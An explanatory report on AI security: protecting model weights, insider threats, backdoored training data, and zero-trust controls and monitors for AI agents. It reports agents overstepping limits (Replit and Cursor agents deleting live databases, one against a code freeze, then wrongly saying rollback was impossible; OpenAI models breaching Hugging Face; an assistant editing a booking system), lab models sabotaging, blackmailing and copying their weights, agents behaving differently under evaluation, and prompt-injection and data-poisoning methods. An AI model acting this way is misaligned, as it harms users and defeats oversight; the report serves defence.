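| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main demands concerning staff | CISA zero-trust stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Least privilege, access logs | Traditional |
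| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys, phishing drills | Initial |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Caps on access, two-person approval | Advanced |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, occasional integrity tests | Optimal |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone with access | No further stage |

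Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At level 3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with limits on the output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and nobody can bypass this requirement. Each new full copy needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive.

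The caps matter because the risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had, hypothetically, a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights or giving in to someone who wants them, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people would do so in a given year would be about 63%. It would be about 10% with 100 people and 2% with 20.

Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company reduces access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND suggests that better software could ease the conflict by letting researchers use the weights without being able to read them. Such software is harder to design than it looks, because an approver might well allow a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight at a time, which an engineer could call a trillion times to copy the whole model.

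### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable. In March 2026 a task force published a first draft of a standard for reaching it, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026). Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put this level of protection in place within six months of deciding to.

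The draft puts the weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, so a researcher can't work with the weights by typing commands. Two people must authorize sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Two cleared people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms, where the draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices.

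Auditors found that the National Security Agency's rule requiring people to enter rooms in pairs did little good when the server racks inside were unlocked. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, and this limit holds even if both people in the room are dishonest. But larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Two colluding custodians would try to get a drive and its key, so the company must guard both as carefully as the network.

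The draft also has each link between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The authors doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they acknowledge that the limit on outgoing data might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page at its host organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

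### What Anthropic built in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and explains four of them at length.

The first is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. A second person must then approve the request, and access expires after a limited time. The security key stops an outsider who has only a phished password, as it did at Cloudflare. An outsider who controls the employee's laptop must still give a reason that satisfies the second person.

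Anthropic does not explain who may approve access or how often approvers refuse. The approver sees a stated purpose before the work begins, much like a manager who approves someone's entry to a privileged group. A researcher with a good reason for access could later use it for something else.

The second control is an allowlist of programs that may run on company devices. It would probably have stopped the unfamiliar wallet app that one of Drift's contributors installed. It may be less effective against a malicious script that runs inside an approved programming tool. Anthropic claims only that the allowlist, together with monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware".

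The third, change management, covers the code repositories that hold weights and security software. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, some changes need extra reviews, and named teams own the most critical files. Claude helps review routine changes. A signature shows whose key was used, which helps investigators, but somebody still has to notice that a change is harmful.

The fourth control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anthropic considers it more experimental than the others, which largely follow established practice elsewhere.

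### How long a theft takes

Model weights are large files, so limiting the rate of outgoing data makes them slow to steal. At 10 megabits per second, sending one terabyte takes about nine days. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits so low that it would detect a theft long before it was complete, even if the thief already controlled much of its network.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte, though. RAND notes that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, a quarter of a common full size. It advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. The table applies both reductions to a one-terabyte model, and its last row uses RAND's example limit.

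| Outgoing limit | Whole file | 4-bit copy | One-tenth of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2 days | 22 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |

Nine days seems like a safe margin, but 22 hours would fit into a weekend. The strictest limit is safe at any of these sizes, and a researcher who needs only charts and test scores might be able to work within it.

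RAND also suggests giving individual researchers a monthly allowance of one gigabyte. A thief with one account would need 83 years to take a terabyte, but a thief who controlled 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or two months if a tenth of it was enough. RAND would therefore also cap the number of accounts that get an allowance.

Rate limits are harder to apply to the servers that answer customers. Suppose a million people use a model at once and each receives 100 tokens, or roughly 400 bytes, per second. A total limit high enough to serve them would let a terabyte out in about 42 minutes. The company would also have to ensure that only ordinary answers can leave those servers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate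 work.

### Which insiders the standard covers

Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against most attempts to steal its model weights, including those by criminal groups and corporate spies. The standard excludes state hackers who single out Anthropic. According to a footnote, it covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access or can request temporary access.

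Anthropic's ASL-3 promise therefore excludes the insiders best placed to steal the weights. Two-party control applies to every employee who requests access to the weights, including these insiders, but Anthropic did not promise to stop them. That was honest, since the company could not be sure the safeguard would hold, and it listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve. But a reader who learned only that ASL-3 covers "internal employees" would wrongly assume that it covers all of them.

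In November 2025 a critic argued that Anthropic was not meeting even this standard. The company ran Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. The critic argued that a team at one of those companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, but Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage without making an exception for its suppliers.

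Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment, including its partners' clouds. Another Anthropic employee said the scenario was out of scope because the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. He later explained that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, whereas the footnote refers to access to the systems that process them. He said he would push for clearer wording.

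The critic was right that few readers would count a rival's executive as an insider. It is less clear whether the theft would work. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designed its servers to give no employee access to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. The critic doubted that today's machines could withstand a skilled team that had unlimited time alone with the hardware. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including multi-party code review and protection against insiders, but it has not published a test of those controls against a partner's own management.

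### Changing a model instead of stealing it

An insider can alter a model by adding a few files to its training data. A limit on outgoing data won't stop him, because he doesn't have to move terabytes out of the company.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes what an attacker could gain by tampering with a model. A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation, then does something harmful, such as writing code with a hidden security flaw. A later, more capable model might have what the paper calls a secret loyalty, pursuing the attacker's interests without any trigger. Unlike a stolen model, a backdoored one reaches every customer who trusts the developer.

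Outsiders can try to tamper with a model's training data by planting text where developers will collect it. One security researcher put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 picked up a phrase that bypassed its safeguards. Outsiders can't be sure their text will get through the developer's filters, but an insider can study the filters and write examples that will pass. In later stages of training, developers mostly use private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access.

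An attacker may need only a few malicious documents to backdoor a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 were enough for models of several sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Leading models are much larger, so the number might not hold for them, but it did not grow with model size across the sizes tested.

If an insider hides 250 poisoned examples in a training set of one million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only a 22% chance of seeing even one, and might not recognize it. Software may not catch them either. In one study that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

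A two-person rule for code covers only part of this problem. Google requires a second engineer to approve code but finds that such reviews don't suit the repeated small experiments of machine learning. A company also needs a second person to approve changes to training data and to the instructions that score a model's answers. That reviewer must be able to see what changed since the last version. A person can check 300 new examples against a description of their purpose, but can't meaningfully review a million at once.

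Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that developers sign each checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and verify the signatures at every stage. This would detect a swapped-in model that was trained elsewhere, but not a model trained on poisoned data that everyone had approved, because that model would have a valid signature.

The rule also has to cover the people in charge. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior engineers, who handle the data directly, and chief executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An approver who works for the requester may find it very hard to refuse. Google's engineers observed the same difficulty with far smaller favours. A company could give final approval of training runs to someone the chief executive can't dismiss unilaterally.

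### Three incidents in 2026

In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had released only to a limited group. They used a contractor's access on the day of that release, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The weak point was control over a third party's access. Two-party control over the weights would not have prevented this, because people can use a model through its normal interface without having the weights.

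The essay describes people using the model, not copying it. The difference matters because Anthropic can close an account but can't recall a stolen file. Still, if a model is dangerous because of its hacking skills, a few days of unauthorized use could do serious harm.

The essay reports that Anthropic had already made two mistakes of its own in March. It misconfigured its content management system, which revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than intended. Later that month, it exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool.

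A second person reviewing the material before publication might have caught either mistake. But the extra reviews Anthropic described in 2025 apply to repositories that hold weights and security software, not to everything the company publishes. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because web pages and source code are tiny compared with weights.

Some of an AI company's most valuable secrets are just as small. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the same essay. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind a model are spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Rate limits can't protect secrets that can be explained in a sentence. The draft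 SL5 standard bans microphones from secure rooms, but the ban helps only if staff hold their sensitive conversations there.

None of the 2026 incidents shows that the controls on weights work, because there is no evidence that anyone tried to get past them. Only the Mythos Preview breach involved intruders, and they came in through a contractor, as the Clorox attacker did.

### Commitments since then

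Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied security requirements to what a model can do. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons required ASL-3. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress required at least ASL-4. That level was meant to stop theft by states, but Anthropic had not yet spelled it out. The company replaced that version in February 2026 and now publishes risk reports and a roadmap of security goals.

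According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the February risk report described limits on outgoing traffic that the network enforces. These are weaker than the hardware limits RAND calls for at level 4, because an attacker who takes over the network equipment might be able to remove the network limits. The essay puts leading AI companies at roughly level 3. That rating may be too high for protection against insiders, since RAND's level 3 covers insiders with access to the weights and Anthropic's ASL-3 did not.

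OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that reaches, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" threshold, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this principle but describes the details as vague or missing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security levels on RAND's scale, up to level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

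Unreleased models deserve this attention. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that companies keep some versions without safeguards so they can test them, and train others to misbehave so that researchers can study them. These would be more useful to a thief than the public version. The essay recommends that companies list all such models and give the riskier ones stronger protection, beginning with those they use only internally.

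Anthropic's roadmap also shows a gap between its current security and the security it aims to have in roughly a year, according to the essay. A company can close exceptions and bypasses to its own controls without new hardware, and Anthropic was still working on this in 2025. The shielded buildings and redesigned chips in the SL5 draft will take much longer, so companies that may want them by 2028 have to start planning now.

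## Zero trust applied to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on behalf of a person or organization. It might read an employee's email, look up a contract and pay an invoice, choosing each step as it goes. It needs access to the company's systems to do this, so a policy engine designed for employees and their laptops must also handle the agent's requests.

### Valid credentials, someone else's instructions

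Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A person who found such instructions in an email would probably recognize that they came from the sender and not from her boss. But *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models have no built-in way to separate trusted instructions from hostile text in the data they process.

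Prompt injection resembles social engineering because both let an attacker use someone else's legitimate access. But some defences against social engineering don't work against prompt injection. Security keys stopped Cloudflare's attackers at the login page, but an attacker who injects instructions into an agent never logs in. The agent is already logged in, and its credentials stay valid during the attack.

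The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access, and many agents inherit all their user's permissions. An employee with access to thousands of files may open a dozen a day, but her agent could open all of them in minutes. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. He can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own.

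An agent's speed also makes theft harder to recognize. A human-resources employee who suddenly opens more than 100 records looks suspicious, but an agent preparing a staffing report might have a good reason to read 5,000 in one morning.

### Google's "Beyond Zero"

In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) propose a successor to Google's BeyondCorp. Both work in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and they report that authorizing tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second is straining its older infrastructure.

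BeyondCorp controls whether a person may open an application. Beyond Zero would instead control each action a person or agent takes on a specific resource, such as exporting one document. The same rules would apply whether the request came through a web page or directly from another program.

To make these decisions, the system needs much more information about the company. AI would process personnel records, project assignments and documents to work out who people are, what they are working on and how sensitive each piece of data is. It has to do this in advance because analyzing them during each request would take too long. The system would also collect server logs, signals from employees' devices, and records of each agent's prompts, plans and tool use.

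Fixed rules provide a minimum level of protection, which Valente and Zalewski call the floor. On top of these rules, a reasoning engine uses AI to judge whether an action makes sense for a particular person or agent at that moment. Quick checks run before the action goes ahead, while slower ones look for patterns across many actions, such as an employee opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs.

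The engine allows, denies or challenges each request. A challenge might require the user to explain the request, touch a security key, get a manager's approval or take a selfie to prove she is at her computer. If the risk looks serious, the system can also impose a containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. The security team may have to interview her and her manager before lifting it.

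The floor matters because an attacker may be able to fool the AI. If the reasoning engine can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it completely still has to get past the fixed rules. But Valente and Zalewski also imagine letting the engine drop some routine checks, such as asking for a security key when the same person appears at the usual hour in the usual place. That would help an attacker who imitated someone's routine, as the Bybit thieves did when they kept to a Safe developer's working hours.

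### SalesGenie and the strategy document

Valente and Zalewski illustrate the design with a hypothetical agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports.

1. An employee gives SalesGenie a prompt, and the agent tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.
2. BeyondCorp checks the employee and the agent. Both have valid identities and certificates, so it allows the request.
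3. Beyond Zero's reasoning engine looks up the employee. He works only on financial-services accounts in the Northeast, and his risk score has risen because he recently tried to reach data that had little to do with his work.
4. The engine looks up the document. It is Highly Confidential, the top level of sensitivity, and normally only the strategy and finance teams use it.
5. The engine finds a policy that requires a relevant work assignment for Highly Confidential data. The employee doesn't have one, so the system issues two challenges.
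6. The employee must confirm that he wanted the agent to open the document. He must then get approval from the team that owns it.
7. He fails to clear the challenges. A slower analysis of his recent actions, which might find that he has been trying to move data out of the company, leads the system to contain his access. In most cases, no human would review that decision.

Step 6 covers both prompt injection and a dishonest employee. If a prompt injection sent SalesGenie to the document, the employee can say that he never asked for it. If he is dishonest, he will confirm the request, but then he has to persuade the document's owners, who know independently of him who needs it.

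The rule that catches him in step 5 is fixed and ordinary. A simple access list limiting the document to the strategy and finance teams would have stopped him without any AI. Valente and Zalewski consider normal access lists too coarse, which is plausible in a company where thousands of people create and share documents. Here the AI mainly labels the document and works out the employee's assignment, so an attacker could target either one. If he can get a document labelled as routine, or get himself added to the right project in the personnel system, the engine will reach the wrong answer even though it follows its rules correctly.

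Beyond Zero is a proposal. Valente and Zalewski describe Google as still moving towards the model, and they report no measurements, such as error rates, delays or results from mock attacks. False alarms could easily make it unworkable. If the engine judged ten million actions a second and wrongly challenged one in a million, users would face 864,000 needless challenges a day. Many users would soon click "yes" without reading the challenges.

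### A policy engine made of AI agents

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an AI system that makes access decisions. The prototype replaces NIST's policy engine with nine AI agents, one of which coordinates the others and issues the final decision.

Three core agents check the requester's identity and certificates and look for signs of a threat. If any of them objects, the system refuses the request immediately. Otherwise, the coordinator can consult five supporting agents about matters such as company policy and recent activity. It combines their scores, giving more weight to the more confident ones, and compares the total with a threshold for the part of the network the requester wants to enter.

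The prototype made the right decision in 95.0% of test scenarios, which is good for a language model reading policies. At that rate, however, a company with 10,000 requests a day would get about 500 wrong decisions. Some would block legitimate work, and others would let in people who should have been kept out. Conventional rules may be crude, but the software that enforces them doesn't misread them 5% of the time.

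Roy and colleagues divide the work among agents as a form of separation of duties. They argue that a compromised agent could at worst block access, but never grant it alone. This is reasonable for the eight agents that advise, but not for the coordinator, which makes the final decision. If all nine run on the same model, a request worded to mislead one may also mislead others. The prototype always picks the model's most probable output to make its decisions repeatable. This makes them easier to audit, but also lets an attacker reuse a request that works.

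### Whose authority an agent carries

A company can reduce its reliance on such judgements by giving each agent much less than its user's full authority.

An agent first needs its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. If it logs in as an employee and deletes files, its deletions will be logged as the employee's, and the company can't shut the agent out without shutting the employee out too. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key that isn't on it.

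Each request should also carry a record of the user and the task behind it. Valente and Zalewski want an industry standard for this, so that a company can trace every action to a specific agent, user and task. The system can then allow an action only if it is permitted for all three. This would prevent the confused deputy problem in another of the guidance's invented cases. A dishonest employee outside the IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so. If the system also checked the employee's permissions, it would block the deletion.

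Credentials should expire when the job is finished. The attackers who robbed KelpDAO explored LayerZero's cloud for more than two weeks with one developer's stolen sessions. The guidance recommends giving an agent credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and having a policy decision point check every request. NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that programs present instead of logging in each time.

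Permissions should also shrink when one agent hands work to another. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a separate design from Agentic-ZTA, models this formally. D is the set of permissions an agent has received through a particular chain of handoffs, and E(t) is the set it may use at time t. The basic rule is E(t) ⊆ D, meaning that the usable permissions can shrink when something goes wrong but can never exceed what the agent received.

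Suppose an employee asks agent A to review a supplier. A asks agent B to read the invoices, and B passes the latest quarter's invoices to agent C. The table uses invented permissions and policies to show how a company might apply the model.

| Agent | Permissions received (D) | Usable after an alarm about A | Usable after an alarm about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read contracts and invoices, email the finance team | None | Read contracts and invoices |
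| B | Read invoices | None | Read invoices |
| C | Read the latest quarter's invoices | None | None |

All three agents still have valid credentials after either alarm. A system that checked only C's credentials would keep serving C after an attacker had taken over A, even though C's instructions ultimately come from A. In the last column, C has read an invoice containing hidden instructions. A can no longer send email, because it might act on what C reported, but it can keep working on an unrelated job for someone else.

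Khan and Syed's model refuses a request if information it needs about the chain is missing or out of date. It can also move an agent into a "jail", an isolated environment with fewer permissions. But it depends on another system to alert it to problems, and it can't undo what an agent has already done. Khan and Syed worked through examples on paper and left experiments for future work.

### Detecting a hijacked agent by what it does

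None of these limits helps if the attacker wants something that the agent, the user and the task all permit. If he wants anything else, a monitor may detect the difference between the task and the agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues built a prototype monitor called AEGIS for the large shared computers that scientists use. An attacker on these machines could hide instructions in the header of an astronomy file, or in a temporary folder that many users' jobs share.

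Before an agent starts, AEGIS gives it a profile that lists the files it may open, the network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send out. A user can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive one from the task description. A monitor in the operating system then records what the agent does and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier.

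The verifier compares each report with the profile. It also compares agents with each other and raises an alert if one writes to a location that another soon reads, since two hijacked agents could pass stolen data this way. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut it off from shared storage, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each on a real machine, and AEGIS detected all twelve. Detection typically took half a second, because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. They also compared AEGIS with other defences on identical records of the attacks. Software that looks for sensitive data leaving the network caught two of the four attacks, as did file auditing and a strict sandbox. Software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

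These results are encouraging, but the same team designed the attacks and the defence. In one test, they switched off four specialized checks one at a time, and each time AEGIS missed exactly one attack. An attack that none of the checks covers might therefore get through. One of the four, a search for known injection phrases, is off by default.

The evidence on false alarms is thin. AEGIS raised none during 42 legitimate actions, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%. AEGIS also needs an accurate profile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect violations of rules missing from the profile, and they recommend human review of profiles where security matters most.

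Detection within half a second can also be too late. The attacks typically sent out between 50 and about 520 bytes before AEGIS detected them, and 50 bytes is enough for many passwords or a cryptographic key. A blockchain payment may need only one request.

### What governments recommend

CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It comes from agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The agencies advise organizations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. They also advise fitting agents into existing security programmes, including zero trust, and assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly.

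Some of the advice applies old rules about insiders to software. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions. Duties can be separated by having one agent read data and another act on it. The agencies suggest requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from a human as well for high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents deserves some suspicion, because agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned invoice are no more independent than LayerZero's signing servers were.

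NIST is still working out the details of agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) proposed a project to test how existing identity standards could work for agents. Candidates include OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The project would begin with agents inside a company, where the company has more control, and leave unknown agents from outside for later.

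They ask the public how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. This unsettled question is a serious difficulty for the whole approach. A payroll clerk's duties change slowly, but an agent that gets a new assignment every few minutes needs new permissions each time, and a person or another program has to choose them.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, says that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST had also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, explains why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. But the session description still called the demonstration project "planned". NIST took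 almost five years to get from its first zero-trust publication to a practice guide with working examples, and companies are already using agents.

### Is an AI agent an insider?

If an AI agent has legitimate access and could do harm with it, a company might treat it like any other insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should do so. Most of its authors work at Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models. The paper notes that official definitions of insider risk don't require malice, because a careless employee can leak a secret too. But most of the government's programmes against insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models.

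Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military lets agents made on its GenAI.mil platform work with its most sensitive unclassified data. The Five Eyes guidance, which two American agencies co-wrote, advises against using agents for sensitive tasks.

In laboratory tests, AI models have sabotaged work, blackmailed people, leaked information and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues caution that models that do these things in a contrived test won't necessarily do them in real use. They recommend testing models in settings that resemble the job, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls to limit the harm if testing and monitoring fail.

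Agents have already exceeded their instructions outside the laboratory. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

In a far more serious case in the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models breached the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models acted against their instructions.

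OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level of its safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns, and that it told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident alone. Nolan reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents.

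OpenAI's new safeguards resemble defenses against insiders. The company reduced standing privileges and separated its systems so that a single compromise should not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. When the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is quick for an office investigation but slow for an agent, and Drift's thieves finished in less than half that time. Anthropic's new tool automatically blocks apparent escape attempts and then alerts a person, which seems better suited to software.

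Unlike with an employee, a company can record everything an AI agent does, test it thousands of times before giving it a job, and run it on a fresh machine that it deletes afterwards. These are large advantages, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. However, the Five Eyes agencies warn that some agents behave differently under evaluation.

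Other defences work less well on agents. The threat of dismissal, which helps deter Google's engineers, probably has little effect on an agent. Investigators look for debts, grievances or foreign contacts in people, but such checks would not have helped with OpenAI's agents. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, attributed their behaviour to seeking high scores rather than to a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan.

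Responding to an incident also requires knowing whether an outsider was behind it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) reserves the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. Prompt injection doesn't count, because the attacker gave the instructions. After an attack by injected email, the company can look for the sender and block similar messages, but when an agent causes harm uninstructed, there may be no attacker to find, and every other copy of the model might do the same. The document also advises companies to expect that highly capable agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes. The NSA left server racks unlocked for years and could hope that nobody would try the doors, but a company with such agents has to assume that one of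 them will exploit a similar mistake.

The biggest difference between AI agents and human employees may be that agents are copies. If a company employs 1,000 clerks and each has a 1% chance of falling for a particular message, an attacker who sends it to all of them can expect to fool about ten. If the company runs 1,000 copies of one model and the message works on that model, the attacker might fool nearly all of them at once.

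## Who approves an AI agent's actions

A company that lets an AI agent act on its systems can have a person approve the agent's actions, have software check them, or do both. Whichever it chooses, something outside the agent has to enforce the decision. In two well-documented incidents, coding agents deleted live data because there was no such outside enforcement.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, according to the AI Incident Database. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. It then told him he could not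 roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reports.

Lemkin's approval rule existed only as text for the agent to read. The agent could write to the live database, and no other software checked whether Lemkin had agreed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback tools and worked on a planning-only mode that can't change live code. Separating the databases is the best of these changes because it protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user isn't watching.

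The second incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Founder Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway deleted the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

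Railway did not require anyone to approve the deletion. It kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its access tokens were broad enough to let an agent doing test work reach production. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes Crane's complaint that there was "No 'type DELETE to confirm.'" But an agent can type "DELETE" too, so a confirmation helps only if the system requires it from a person.

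Railway recovered the data within days. According to Tom's Hardware, it also extended its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours. This delay is a form of time lock, which Drift lacked.

### Choosing what a person sees

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one. The checking would take nearly 17 hours a day, the work of about two full-time reviewers. If only 1% of the actions go to a person, checking them takes 10 minutes. A company with 1,000 such agents would still need about 167 hours of checking a day, the work of about 21 people.

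The 1% should consist of actions that are hard to undo, reach people outside the company, cost a lot or change who has access to what. The table gives examples of rules a company might use.

| Kind of action | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Deleting a database | A person approves, and the deletion waits 48 hours |
| Outward-facing | Emailing a file to a stranger | A person approves any recipient who isn't on a fixed list |
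| Costly | Renting hundreds of servers | A person approves spending above a daily total |
| Permission-changing | Making an account an administrator | Someone other than the agent's user approves |

An AI agent doesn't need approval to read public documents or edit a draft that staff can easily restore. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has more than twenty default rules about what to block. The blocked actions include disabling logs, sending untested changes straight to a live system and changing the agent's own permissions.

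Preventing an agent from changing the approval rules matters most, because an agent that can edit the rules can exempt itself from them. The database, payment system or cloud provider should enforce the rules, and the agent's credentials should not allow it to change them. The agent also shouldn't decide which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

Another AI model can help sort the actions, but it makes mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a model label software tools by reading their descriptions. When Yan used the labels to simulate a ban on each kind of action, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. A company probably has few tools that can delete data or move money, so a person could check the labels on those.

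### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running most commands. They accepted 93% of these requests by Anthropic's earlier count, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no when asked about something they care about.

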